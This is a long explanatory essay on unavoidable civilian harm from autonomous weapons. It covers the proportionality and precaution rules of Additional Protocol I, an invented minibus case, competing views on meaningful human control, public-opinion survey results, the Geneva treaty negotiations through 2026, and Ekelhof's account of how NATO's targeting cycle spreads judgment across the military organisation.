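# Unavoidable civilian harm from autonomous weapons, and who should make the ethical judgment

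## When an attack cannot avoid harming civilians

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, many of them to shoot down incoming missiles, and the law of war applies to them as it does to a rifle or a manned bomber. That law permits an attack on a military target even when civilians nearby will probably die, provided that the attacker has taken the practicable steps to spare them and the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. A bomber pilot who sees a crowd at the target can still make that judgment late in the attack, but an autonomous weapon may reach the crowd when no one is monitoring the attack any longer. Lawyers, officers and philosophers disagree about who should make the judgment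 in such a case, and whether software could make it.

No treaty specifically governs the use of autonomous weapons in attacks that will harm civilians. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. For now, the general rules on attacks that states wrote in 1977 apply.

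### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The definition above follows the one in United States policy, which covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses much the same definition. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes selection as searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. It counts the guns and missiles that protect ships or vehicles from incoming fire as existing examples, along with some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Lundgren and Wood add missiles that home in on radar signals,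 and even landmines.

Definitions of autonomous weapons remain in dispute, partly because much depends on them. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard high enough that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is too broad, since a system that only shoots down missiles would qualify whenever the debris could land on a town. The broad definition still suits the question here, because even an unsophisticated weapon can reach a target that has changed since launch.

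Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon does not fire until that person acts. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon can proceed on its own while someone watches and can step in. With people *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without them once activated. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, calls the line between the last two a matter of degree, because a commander who can switch on a sentry gun can also switch it off, but the gun picks its own targets in between. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome both allow human control, but they work much faster than a person can monitor and react. An operator with an abort button has a real chance to intervene given a clear picture and twenty seconds, but little chance with half a second or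 a broken radio link, even if the weapon is still described as "on the loop".

### Expected harm, accidents and harm on every side

Discussions of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons often run together three kinds of case that call for different remedies.

Most of the law concerns collateral harm that the attacker expected and accepted. A Canadian military manual gives the example of an air strike on an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the field beside it. The attacker foresees that the farmer may die, weighs that risk against the military advantage of destroying the dump, and attacks.

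An accident is harm that nobody intended or expected, caused by a malfunction, wrong data or a mistaken identification. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes a case from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April 1999, after a series of attacks on a convoy that they took to be military, NATO planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that civilian vehicles were travelling among the military ones, and cancelled all attacks. Nobody had weighed the harm to the people in those civilian vehicles against a military gain before the first strikes, because nobody had known they were there. Quéguiner, like many writers, groups the victims of mistaken identification and the victims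 of inevitable side effects together as "collateral casualties". The distinction matters for autonomous weapons because better sensors and more careful checking reduce accidents but do not protect the farmer, whom the attacker has already seen.

Civilian harm can be "unavoidable" in two senses. Lawyers commonly say that collateral harm is often unavoidable in war, meaning that no feasible precaution will remove it *if the attack goes ahead*. The attacker can still avoid it by leaving the target alone. In a stricter sense, harm is unavoidable when it follows from every option, including calling off the attack, because the target will go on to kill people if it survives. The usual advice to hold fire when in doubt is much weaker in this second case, since holding fire may also lead to deaths.

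### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and target only military objectives. Even when the target is military, the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits any attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary law for the ICRC, list this as Rule 14 and find that it binds the parties in both international and internal wars. Its customary status matters because some military powers, including the United States, have never ratified the Protocol.

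The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attacker could know at the time. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Whether an attack complies with the rule therefore does not depend on how many people it actually kills.

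Article 57 adds the duty of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack whose expected harm would be excessive. Related treaties define "feasible" as what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Quéguiner gives examples from two wars. In the 1991 Gulf war, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges along their length, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall into the river instead of on houses. In Iraq in 2003, American forces tried to bomb urban targets at night, when the streets were empty. The duty applies even when the harm would be proportionate, so an attacker who could have spared the farmer by waiting an hour, without losing any military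 advantage, should have waited.

Under Article 57(2)(b), which applies to a weapon already on its way, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive. The preceding duties fall on "those who plan or decide", but this provision does not specify who must cancel the attack. Quéguiner reads it as binding at every level, and above all on the people who carry out the attack, who may learn things the planners could not have known. The duty can apply even after release. A NATO briefing in April 1999 included an account of a pilot who had launched a guided weapon at a radar site, noticed a church close by, and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

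Other lawyers would ask less of the person carrying out the attack. Quéguiner reports their argument with the example of a plan to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river. Each pilot may find that one bridge is not worth the civilian deaths, although the operation as a whole is. On this view, the pilot should leave that judgment to the planners. Quéguiner answers with the example of a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians take shelter under the target bridge. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least pause to let them leave or ask for confirmation of the order. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the duty to cancel exists for facts that the planners lack, such as the presence of the civilians the driver sees. The pilot has no such fact, and lacks the planners' view of the whole operation.

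Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about twenty military, academic and government experts. Several of them held that a pilot or infantry soldier who finds more civilians at the target than expected must reassess proportionality. But participants also noted that many pilots now never see the target, because their bombs fly to preprogrammed coordinates, and that an infantry soldier is more likely to suspend the attack and report than to fully reassess proportionality.

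Autonomous weapons make the phrase "becomes apparent" harder to interpret. Suppose the weapon's camera registers a crowd while nobody is watching the feed. If the duty to cancel arises only when a person sees the crowd, an attacker could escape the duty by not looking, which is hard to reconcile with the Protocol's general demand for "constant care" to spare civilians. It seems more reasonable to read the duty as requiring whoever launches the weapon to arrange beforehand a way to stop it, though the text does not specify whether a person or a machine must be able to do so.

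### Why "excessive" has no formula

Proportionality requires comparing deaths, injuries and ruined buildings with a military advantage, which may be a destroyed tank, a road, or a day's delay to an enemy advance. These have no common unit. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values", and according to an Israeli military manual cited by Gisel, no set formula exists. The committee suggested asking what a "reasonable military commander" would decide.

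Military manuals mostly illustrate the rule with easy cases, such as shelling a village because of one sniper, which is excessive, or the strike beside the ploughing farmer, which is not. Opinions vary widely on the cases in between. Gisel's experts considered a strike expected to kill the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and around fifteen civilians, destroy a house and damage a nearby school. One expert felt there was no straight answer. In a case about an attack on fuel tankers, Germany's federal prosecutor reasoned that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been disproportionate, given the tankers and the senior Taliban figures at the site. Some participants in Quebec had put one hypothetical to different armed forces and received radically different answers.

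The value of the target also depends on the situation. Most of the experts accepted that destroying a tank about to fire on one's own soldiers brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank when it is idle, and can therefore justify more civilian harm. But they generally agreed that civilian lives count equally, whichever side the civilians belong to.

Even so, commanders cancel attacks because of the rule, and most of the experts thought it could work while leaving commanders some discretion, much as judges have when they apply a standard of reasonableness. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the interests of the civilian population should prevail in doubtful cases. But the treaty, the manuals and the few court judgments do not give a number that a programmer could put into a weapon.

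### An invented case: the minibus

The following case is invented, and its figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. A commander sends an autonomous weapon against a mobile missile launcher on an open road. The estimate before launch is at most one civilian death. Twenty seconds before impact, a minibus with eight people in it stops beside the launcher. If the weapon strikes now, the expected number of civilian deaths is 5. If it breaks off, it can come down harmlessly in a field, but the launcher survives and may fire on a town before anyone can attack it again. Such a salvo would kill an expected 12 people. Call the chance that the launcher fires first *p*. Breaking off then costs an expected 12*p* lives, and the two options are equal when

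12*p* = 5, so *p* = 5/12, or about 0.42.

Striking leads to fewer expected deaths only if *p* is above that value. Before the minibus stopped, a strike was expected to kill at most one person, so the break-even value was at most 1/12, or about 0.08. For any *p* between roughly 0.08 and 0.42, the minibus's arrival therefore makes breaking off, rather than striking, the option with fewer expected deaths. This calculation assumes that a strike is certain to destroy the launcher. If it succeeds only four times in five, some of the 12 may die even after a strike, and the break-even value rises to about 0.52.

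Nobody on the scene can measure *p*. It depends on the orders and intentions of the launcher's crew, on whether the missiles are ready, and on how soon another weapon could reach the spot. An intelligence officer might honestly put it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected deaths from breaking off would then be between 2.4 and 8.4, and because 5 is near the middle of that range, the calculation doesn't settle whether to attack. The harm is also strictly unavoidable only in expectation. If the crew was never going to fire, breaking off would have led to no deaths, but no one can know that in time.

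The legal test in Article 51 is different in any case. It weighs the 5 expected deaths against the military advantage of destroying the launcher, rather than comparing the total deaths on each side. That advantage includes removing the danger to troops and bases, and there is no fixed formula for converting it into a number of lives. A strike might be lawful at a low *p* because the launcher matters a great deal to the campaign.

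It is unsettled whether protecting the people in the town counts in the legal comparison. Several of Gisel's experts thought that protecting civilians from attack is a military advantage, since that is sometimes the whole purpose of an operation. Otherwise, they pointed out, a strike on a low-ranking fighter about to commit a massacre could be unlawful merely because it would kill a few bystanders. A few others could not see how such an advantage was "military". They also worried about the implications, saying that no one would accept 3,000 to 4,000 incidental deaths to stop an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. One expert observed that when an attack aims to foil another attack on civilians, the comparison is between civilian lives on both sides. Gisel notes that the question of how to balance them remains. "Excessive" does not mean "more than the number saved", and no court has set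 a ratio.

The proportionality rule also prohibits some attacks but never requires one, so a high *p* does not by itself oblige anyone to hit the launcher. One of the experts did suggest that soldiers might have a duty to attack snipers who were shooting at civilians, but that duty would not come from the proportionality rule. The law therefore nearly always allows an attacker to break off. Breaking off may still be the worse choice ethically, and a person or program that considers only the legal limit will miss this.

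### Who could judge, and when

Someone could judge the minibus case at three moments. Before launch, a commander decides whether the launcher is worth attacking, how much civilian harm to accept, and where and for how long the weapon may search. At release, the operator, meaning the person who launches, supervises or steers the weapon, has a newer picture, but it still shows an empty road. At the third moment, the weapon is in flight, the minibus is on the road, and twenty seconds remain.

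Each of four candidates for making the ethical judgment has serious defenders. The first is the operator, who may be the last person able to stop the weapon. The second is the military organisation as a whole, whose planners, lawyers, intelligence staff and officers each settle part of the question during the targeting cycle, the repeated process of picking targets, attacking them and assessing the result. The third is the commander, who would judge before launch by setting limits on the weapon. The fourth is the machine, which would estimate the harm and make the choice itself. Who makes the judgment also affects who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

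Each candidate does not correspond to a single moment. An operator may judge at release and again in flight. A limit that a commander set hours earlier takes effect in flight, through software, when no one is watching. If that limit is one civilian near the launcher and the weapon detects the minibus, it breaks off the attack regardless of *p*. A commander who wants the danger to the town to count must either give the weapon an estimate of *p* in advance or keep a person able to intervene.

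## The view that a person must judge each attack

Many campaigners, lawyers and governments want the law to require that a person be able to intervene, rather than leaving that choice to the commander. In a series of papers from 2013 onwards, the British organisation Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which became the usual wording of this demand. The words "individual attacks" matter because people also control a weapon in a looser sense when they design it or send it to a war zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate. They think it caught on partly because it was ambiguous enough for governments with different aims to endorse. It also allowed governments that could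 not agree on what makes a weapon autonomous to discuss how much control people should keep over weapons of any kind.

The ICRC took a similar position in May 2021, when it warned of a loss of human control and judgment in the use of force and called for binding rules. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour is unpredictable by design. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under strict limits, including human supervision and the power to veto. Human Rights Watch goes further. It coordinated the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, and it has warned that nobody may be accountable for what such weapons do.

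These organisations all want someone to consider each particular attack and the people near it, not only to approve a type of attack in advance. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, objects that focusing on the moment of use overlooks how militaries work in practice.

### What the person is for

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, try to say what would make human control "meaningful". They argue that the person must fill three roles at once, which they call fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

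As a fail-safe, the person stops the weapon from attacking civilians by mistake or causing excessive collateral harm. Machine-vision systems can make errors that no person would. In adversarial tests, where researchers search for inputs that fool a system, image classifiers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that a weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still fail disastrously in a case that a soldier would have found easy. Those tests are more than five years old and don't show how often current weapons err, but the argument depends only on people and machines erring in different ways.

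A person's judgment can help even if it is less reliable than the weapon's. Suppose, hypothetically, that a weapon fails to detect civilians in 1 attack in 100 and a person watching the same scene misses them in 5 in 100. If these failures are independent, both miss the civilians in only 1 attack in 2,000. The benefit shrinks if the person sees only what the weapon's software highlights or habitually agrees with it.

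In the minibus case, an operator acting as a fail-safe needs a live picture of the road and a working radio link, and must be free to use both within twenty seconds. The operator could then notice that the weapon had mistaken the minibus for a second launcher. But a fail-safe also needs a safe state to return to. A train whose signals fail can stop on the track, usually without hurting anyone. But if the weapon comes down in a field, the launcher may still fire on the town, and the operator's camera does not show how likely that is.

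The second role concerns criminal law. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge. When software has chosen the target, the commander, programmers and manufacturers may all be able to say truthfully that nobody could have predicted the choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a person close enough to the decision for a court to hold that person responsible. They reject the alternative of making the state pay for all the damage regardless of fault, because compensation does not punish individuals.

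For the minibus, this means that someone must know about the passengers when the weapon strikes and must have had a real chance to stop it. That person would answer for the decision, though not necessarily as a criminal. The attack is not a war crime if the five expected deaths are not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher. Holding that person responsible could also be unfair, since an operator with twenty seconds and a blurred picture could be blamed for a situation that other people created.

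The third role is based on human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a moral agent should make decisions about the lives of people in a war, including combatants, and they do not think a weapon is one. They draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks an attack by a machine is disrespectful because nobody has decided whether the target should live or die. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, sees no more disrespect in this than in a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her comparison reduces killing someone to checking that the target is legitimate.

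On this view, a person must decide whether to accept the deaths of the people in the minibus, even if software with the same information would make the same choice. A limit set before launch would not be enough, because the commander who chose a limit of one civilian never considered these eight people.

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out a difficulty with such arguments. When people program and deploy a weapon that then carries out a lawful attack, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. The soldier may be firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters, without having considered the victims at all. So either the dignity argument also counts against a good deal of ordinary artillery fire, or its proponents need a further reason to single out autonomous weapons.

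### How much control, and over which weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the degree of human control to vary by weapon. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive where civilians are present, because it lets a weapon search for hours while conditions change. But a ban on all autonomy would cover Iron Dome and Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles and draw few objections. Requiring only human supervision suits those systems, but offensive weapons may become too fast for a supervisor to follow.

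They propose a set of conditional rules instead. Each rule would prescribe one of five levels of control, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They adapt these levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default, for any weapon |
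| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default, for any weapon |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack | By agreed exception, for targets that planners have already chosen, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems that target objects |
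| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits of time and area are so tight that the choice of target is really the operator's |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception, and any weapon they had not discussed would need level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this default as the main difference between their scheme and the ICRC's, which has no equally strict rule for weapons outside its two bans. They worry that without this default, a government could field a new kind of weapon that nobody had thought to prohibit.

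Amoroso and Tamburrini consider one mode of the British Brimstone missile a borderline case. In this mode, an operator marks out an area called a kill box, and the missile searches it for targets. The operator must believe that the box contains something worth hitting, or the missile is wasted. They still conclude that the missile chooses the target, and they would not make an exception for it. They add that an earlier version, which could work only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently sought a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. So at least one air force has treated direct human selection of targets as a practical requirement in a war fought among civilians.

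The weapon in the minibus case attacks a crewed vehicle on a road that civilians use, so it would need level 1 or 2. If planners had chosen that particular launcher in advance, level 3 might be enough, with an operator confirming just before the attack that nothing had changed.

But none of this guarantees that anyone can save the passengers. Levels 1 to 3 specify who chooses or approves the target before the attack begins, and only level 4 includes a power to abort afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini place most fire-and-forget missiles at level 1, the highest, because the missiles lock on to a target that a person has selected. If the minibus arrived after release, such a missile would still hit the launcher and kill people in the minibus. A person would have judged the attack, but only while the road was empty. The fail-safe role seems to depend on how late a person can still change the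 outcome, which the five levels do not measure. Requiring an abort link whenever the flight is long enough for the scene to change would repair the scheme, though it would rule out some missiles that Amoroso and Tamburrini now rate highly.

### The freedom to refuse a lawful attack

Shany and Shereshevsky want a person to be able to intervene while an autonomous weapon is engaging its target. They hold this view even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that such weapons might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, which would make the case for a human fail-safe much weaker.

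Supporters of this view start from the law of war, which permits attacks but never requires them. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets even when they are bathing or smoking a cigarette, but the person aiming at them may let them live. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such cases in *Just and Unjust Wars*. In one, from the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held his fire because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist".

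Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, feared that autonomous weapons would take away the moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would fire in those moments. Shany and Shereshevsky add that the effect would build up over a whole war. Armies now use only part of the force the law allows, but autonomous weapons might use all of it, against every legitimate target, all the time.

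Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that a person will do otherwise, whether from pity, principle or whim, so their argument does not depend on soldiers being kind. While that possibility exists, the people under attack have some reason to hope, and the soldiers are more than parts of a mechanism. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this as part of human dignity.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering from using autonomous weapons could outweigh the loss of choice. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back from lawful attacks, as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

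The second concession may be larger than they suppose. A weapon can use less force than the law permits without imitating pity, because a commander can give it a stricter limit, such as the limit of one civilian in the minibus case. Commanders can already do this, so the prediction that autonomous weapons will use all the force the law allows is a prediction about what commanders will order. A fixed limit still cannot provide an unplanned change of mind, and that part of the argument remains.

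The value of that part depends on how specific the choice has to be. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also chosen to attack and could have refused. Shany and Shereshevsky must therefore hold that a choice to launch is too general, and that someone has to choose the particular target. A pilot who drops a bomb on preprogrammed coordinates does make a choice about one target, but never sees who is there and may be unable to call the bomb back after releasing it, so the people there have little more to hope for than people attacked by an autonomous weapon.

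Shany and Shereshevsky also accept less human control than Amoroso and Tamburrini do. They conclude that software that recommends targets for a person to approve leaves human agency intact, even if the person tends to defer to it, because the person remains formally free to refuse. An officer who approves each recommendation after a glance might therefore satisfy their argument about choice but be useless as a fail-safe. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that over-reliance on software could cause serious harm, but treat it as a separate problem.

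### Mercy and cruelty

The freedom that let Orwell hold his fire also lets soldiers kill out of anger or revenge. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller raises this objection to arguments from compassion. Anyone who counts the lives that soldiers spare must also count the civilians they deliberately kill. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they are defending choice, not compassion. But a soldier who commits a massacre is also making a choice, so the problem remains.

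A better answer is that the law allows soldiers to show more mercy than it demands but forbids them to kill people it protects. A military could build the same asymmetry into a weapon by letting the operator cancel attacks but not order any that the software's limits exclude. With such a weapon, Orwell could have spared the man with the trousers, and a vengeful operator could not direct it at a crowd. An operator could still be cruel by canceling strikes when the bystanders belonged to one ethnic group but not another, though a veto would never add to the deaths at the target.

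Refusing to strike could add to deaths elsewhere. Walzer's soldiers spared an enemy who usually posed no immediate danger. The operator who spares the minibus may be leaving the launcher free to fire on the town. At a *p* of 0.6, breaking off leads to an expected 7.2 deaths, against 5 for striking, and the people it saves are the ones on the operator's screen. Some operators would call that mercy, but the people in the town might reasonably disagree. When every option causes harm, the freedom to refuse is still a valuable protection against rigid orders, but refusing is not automatically the humane choice.

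### The case for a ban

Some holders of this view conclude that states should prohibit certain autonomous weapons, but they disagree about which ones. Human Rights Watch and its allies have sought the widest ban. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable by design. Amoroso and Tamburrini would exclude nearly everything at level 5. Instead of an absolute prohibition, Shany and Shereshevsky would require any government that wants such a weapon to show, when it reviews the weapon's legality, that better compliance with the law makes up for the loss of human choice.

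A ban on weapons that target people would probably not cover the weapon in the minibus case, because that weapon targets a missile launcher. The civilians die as bystanders, and a weapon that targets vehicles endangers bystanders as much as one that targets soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this gap by grouping crewed vehicles with human targets. The ICRC relies on its second set of rules, the limits and the human veto, to protect people near a military object.

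Supporters of a ban can argue that it is clearer, and so easier to enforce, than a requirement for "meaningful" control, which each government would interpret for itself. But a ban would remain in place even if autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians than soldiers do. People who think a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself can accept that, but those who object mainly to mistakes have a strong reason to prefer rules that states can revise.

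Existing law offers some support for requiring human control. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases treaties do not cover. They find stronger support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, stated that countries should not put into operation autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. The committee did not say that establishing this was impossible. The two doubt that many states would accept an obligation drawn from such general principles, and they would prefer a new treaty rule.

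### What the public thinks

The Martens clause gives public opinion some legal relevance. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). They rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three involved lethal force, with increasing autonomy: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

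In all nine countries, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system lowest of all. But they did not reject even that system outright. Its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one passage, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Across the six uses taken together, each extra point of principled objection went with a change of −0.01 in support, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with a rise of 0.45, and each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, with a rise of 0.17. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, principled objection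 did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, with a standardised effect of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits.

The survey is good evidence that people in very different countries are uneasy about lethal force without human involvement, but weaker evidence for a rule that a person must judge each attack. Every combination of lethality and autonomy had only one scenario, so the last scenario's low rating may partly reflect that it alone mentions destroying anything. That scenario describes a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have met more principled opposition. It does not mention civilians, and nobody asked respondents whether they would accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have recent experience of war.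 Even a large majority against autonomous weapons would not show that using them is wrong, though it might help a government justify a treaty.

### The negotiations in Geneva

States have done most of their work on a possible treaty rule in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control", but states did not agree to that. In 2023 they instead asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session.

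The draft that the group discussed in September 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), delegations disagreed about what it meant. The phrase combines the language of United States policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with that of Article 36 and the ICRC, which speak of control. "Context-appropriate" fits the idea that control should vary with the weapon and its use. But the phrase does not specify who must exercise the judgment, or whether that person must still be able to act after launch. In the minibus case, one government could say that the commander's limit of one civilian was enough judgment and control for an open road, while another could insist on an operator with a live link.

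Agreement on any part of the draft was also provisional. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Support for turning the draft into a treaty still grew. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later the number was above 70, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes two proposals for negotiations that followed. Seven countries from different regions wanted twenty-five days of talks and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador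 due to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

The review conference in November accepted neither plan. Jurist reports that its final document gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties could block a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Until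 states agree on such rules, each government will decide, within the general law of war, whether anyone must be able to stop an autonomous weapon after launch.

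## The view that judgment is spread across the military organisation

In some routine air strikes, the pilot makes almost no judgment about the attack, because other people have already decided whether the target is lawful and how much civilian harm to accept. The demand that a person judge each attack assumes that whoever fires a weapon today does make that judgment. Merel Ekelhof argues from such cases that human control belongs to the military organisation as a whole, and that anyone who looks only at the operator and the weapon will miss most of it.

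### Ekelhof's research

Outsiders know little about targeting, partly because armed forces restrict many of the documents. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on formal interviews and informal conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers, operators, commanders and "weaponeers", the specialists who match weapons to targets. Ekelhof also took part in targeting courses and wargames, and watched exercises and simulations. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, and the defence ministry cleared the article for publication.

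This access let her describe work that published doctrine covers only in outline. But her interviewees are anonymous and were describing a process they run themselves. The article also has no sample of strikes to show how often each safeguard worked, so it is better evidence of how Western forces divide the work than of how well they do it.

### The six phases of NATO's targeting cycle

NATO's process starts with a political decision by the North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, that an intervention is necessary. The Council also issues broad guidance, including the sets of targets that forces may consider, such as air defences or supply depots. A joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then works through six phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has since replaced the edition that Ekelhof used, but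 she notes that doctrines with a different number of phases contain essentially the same steps.

In phase one, the commander turns the political guidance into military objectives and tasks, and passes on restrictions on collateral harm. People further down the chain of command can lose sight of these aims. Ekelhof cites a US Air Force warning that targeting may then become "blind target servicing", in which units work through a list without asking what the attacks are for.

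Most of the choosing happens in phase two, target development. Analysts study how an enemy's forces or facilities work as a system, which can take many months. If the target is an oil refinery, for example, they need to know where to hit it, because hitting the wrong point could start a fire that endangers people living nearby. Other staff check the intelligence and ask whether attacking the target would be lawful, how much collateral harm is likely, and what would follow from *not* attacking it. The targets then go to a board of legal and political advisers and representatives of the air, land, maritime and special forces. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. When harm is unavoidable in the strict sense, the question about not attacking is especially important, because answering it involves considering the deaths the target might cause if it survives.

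In phase three, specialists choose a suitable weapon for each target and predict the collateral harm, so that the commander can judge whether it would be excessive. They may also recommend precautions. In phase four, the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to forces, along with any restrictions. In phase five, the assigned unit repeats much of this analysis in more detail, including the feasible precautions, and carries out the attack. In phase six, staff assess whether the attack was effective and lawful, and their findings inform the next round of objectives. Civilian harm is hard to see from the air, so the assessment may require people on the ground.

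The debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on phase five, when a unit carries out the attack in six steps. It finds the target, fixes its location and identity, tracks it, "targets" it by checking the rules and the risks to civilians and friendly forces, engages it, and assesses the result. Ekelhof thinks this focus is too narrow. The ICRC counts selecting a target among the "critical functions" of a weapon, but in a planned campaign people select most targets in phase two, before anyone has chosen a weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. She does not vouch for the figure but considers their role vital and often decisive.

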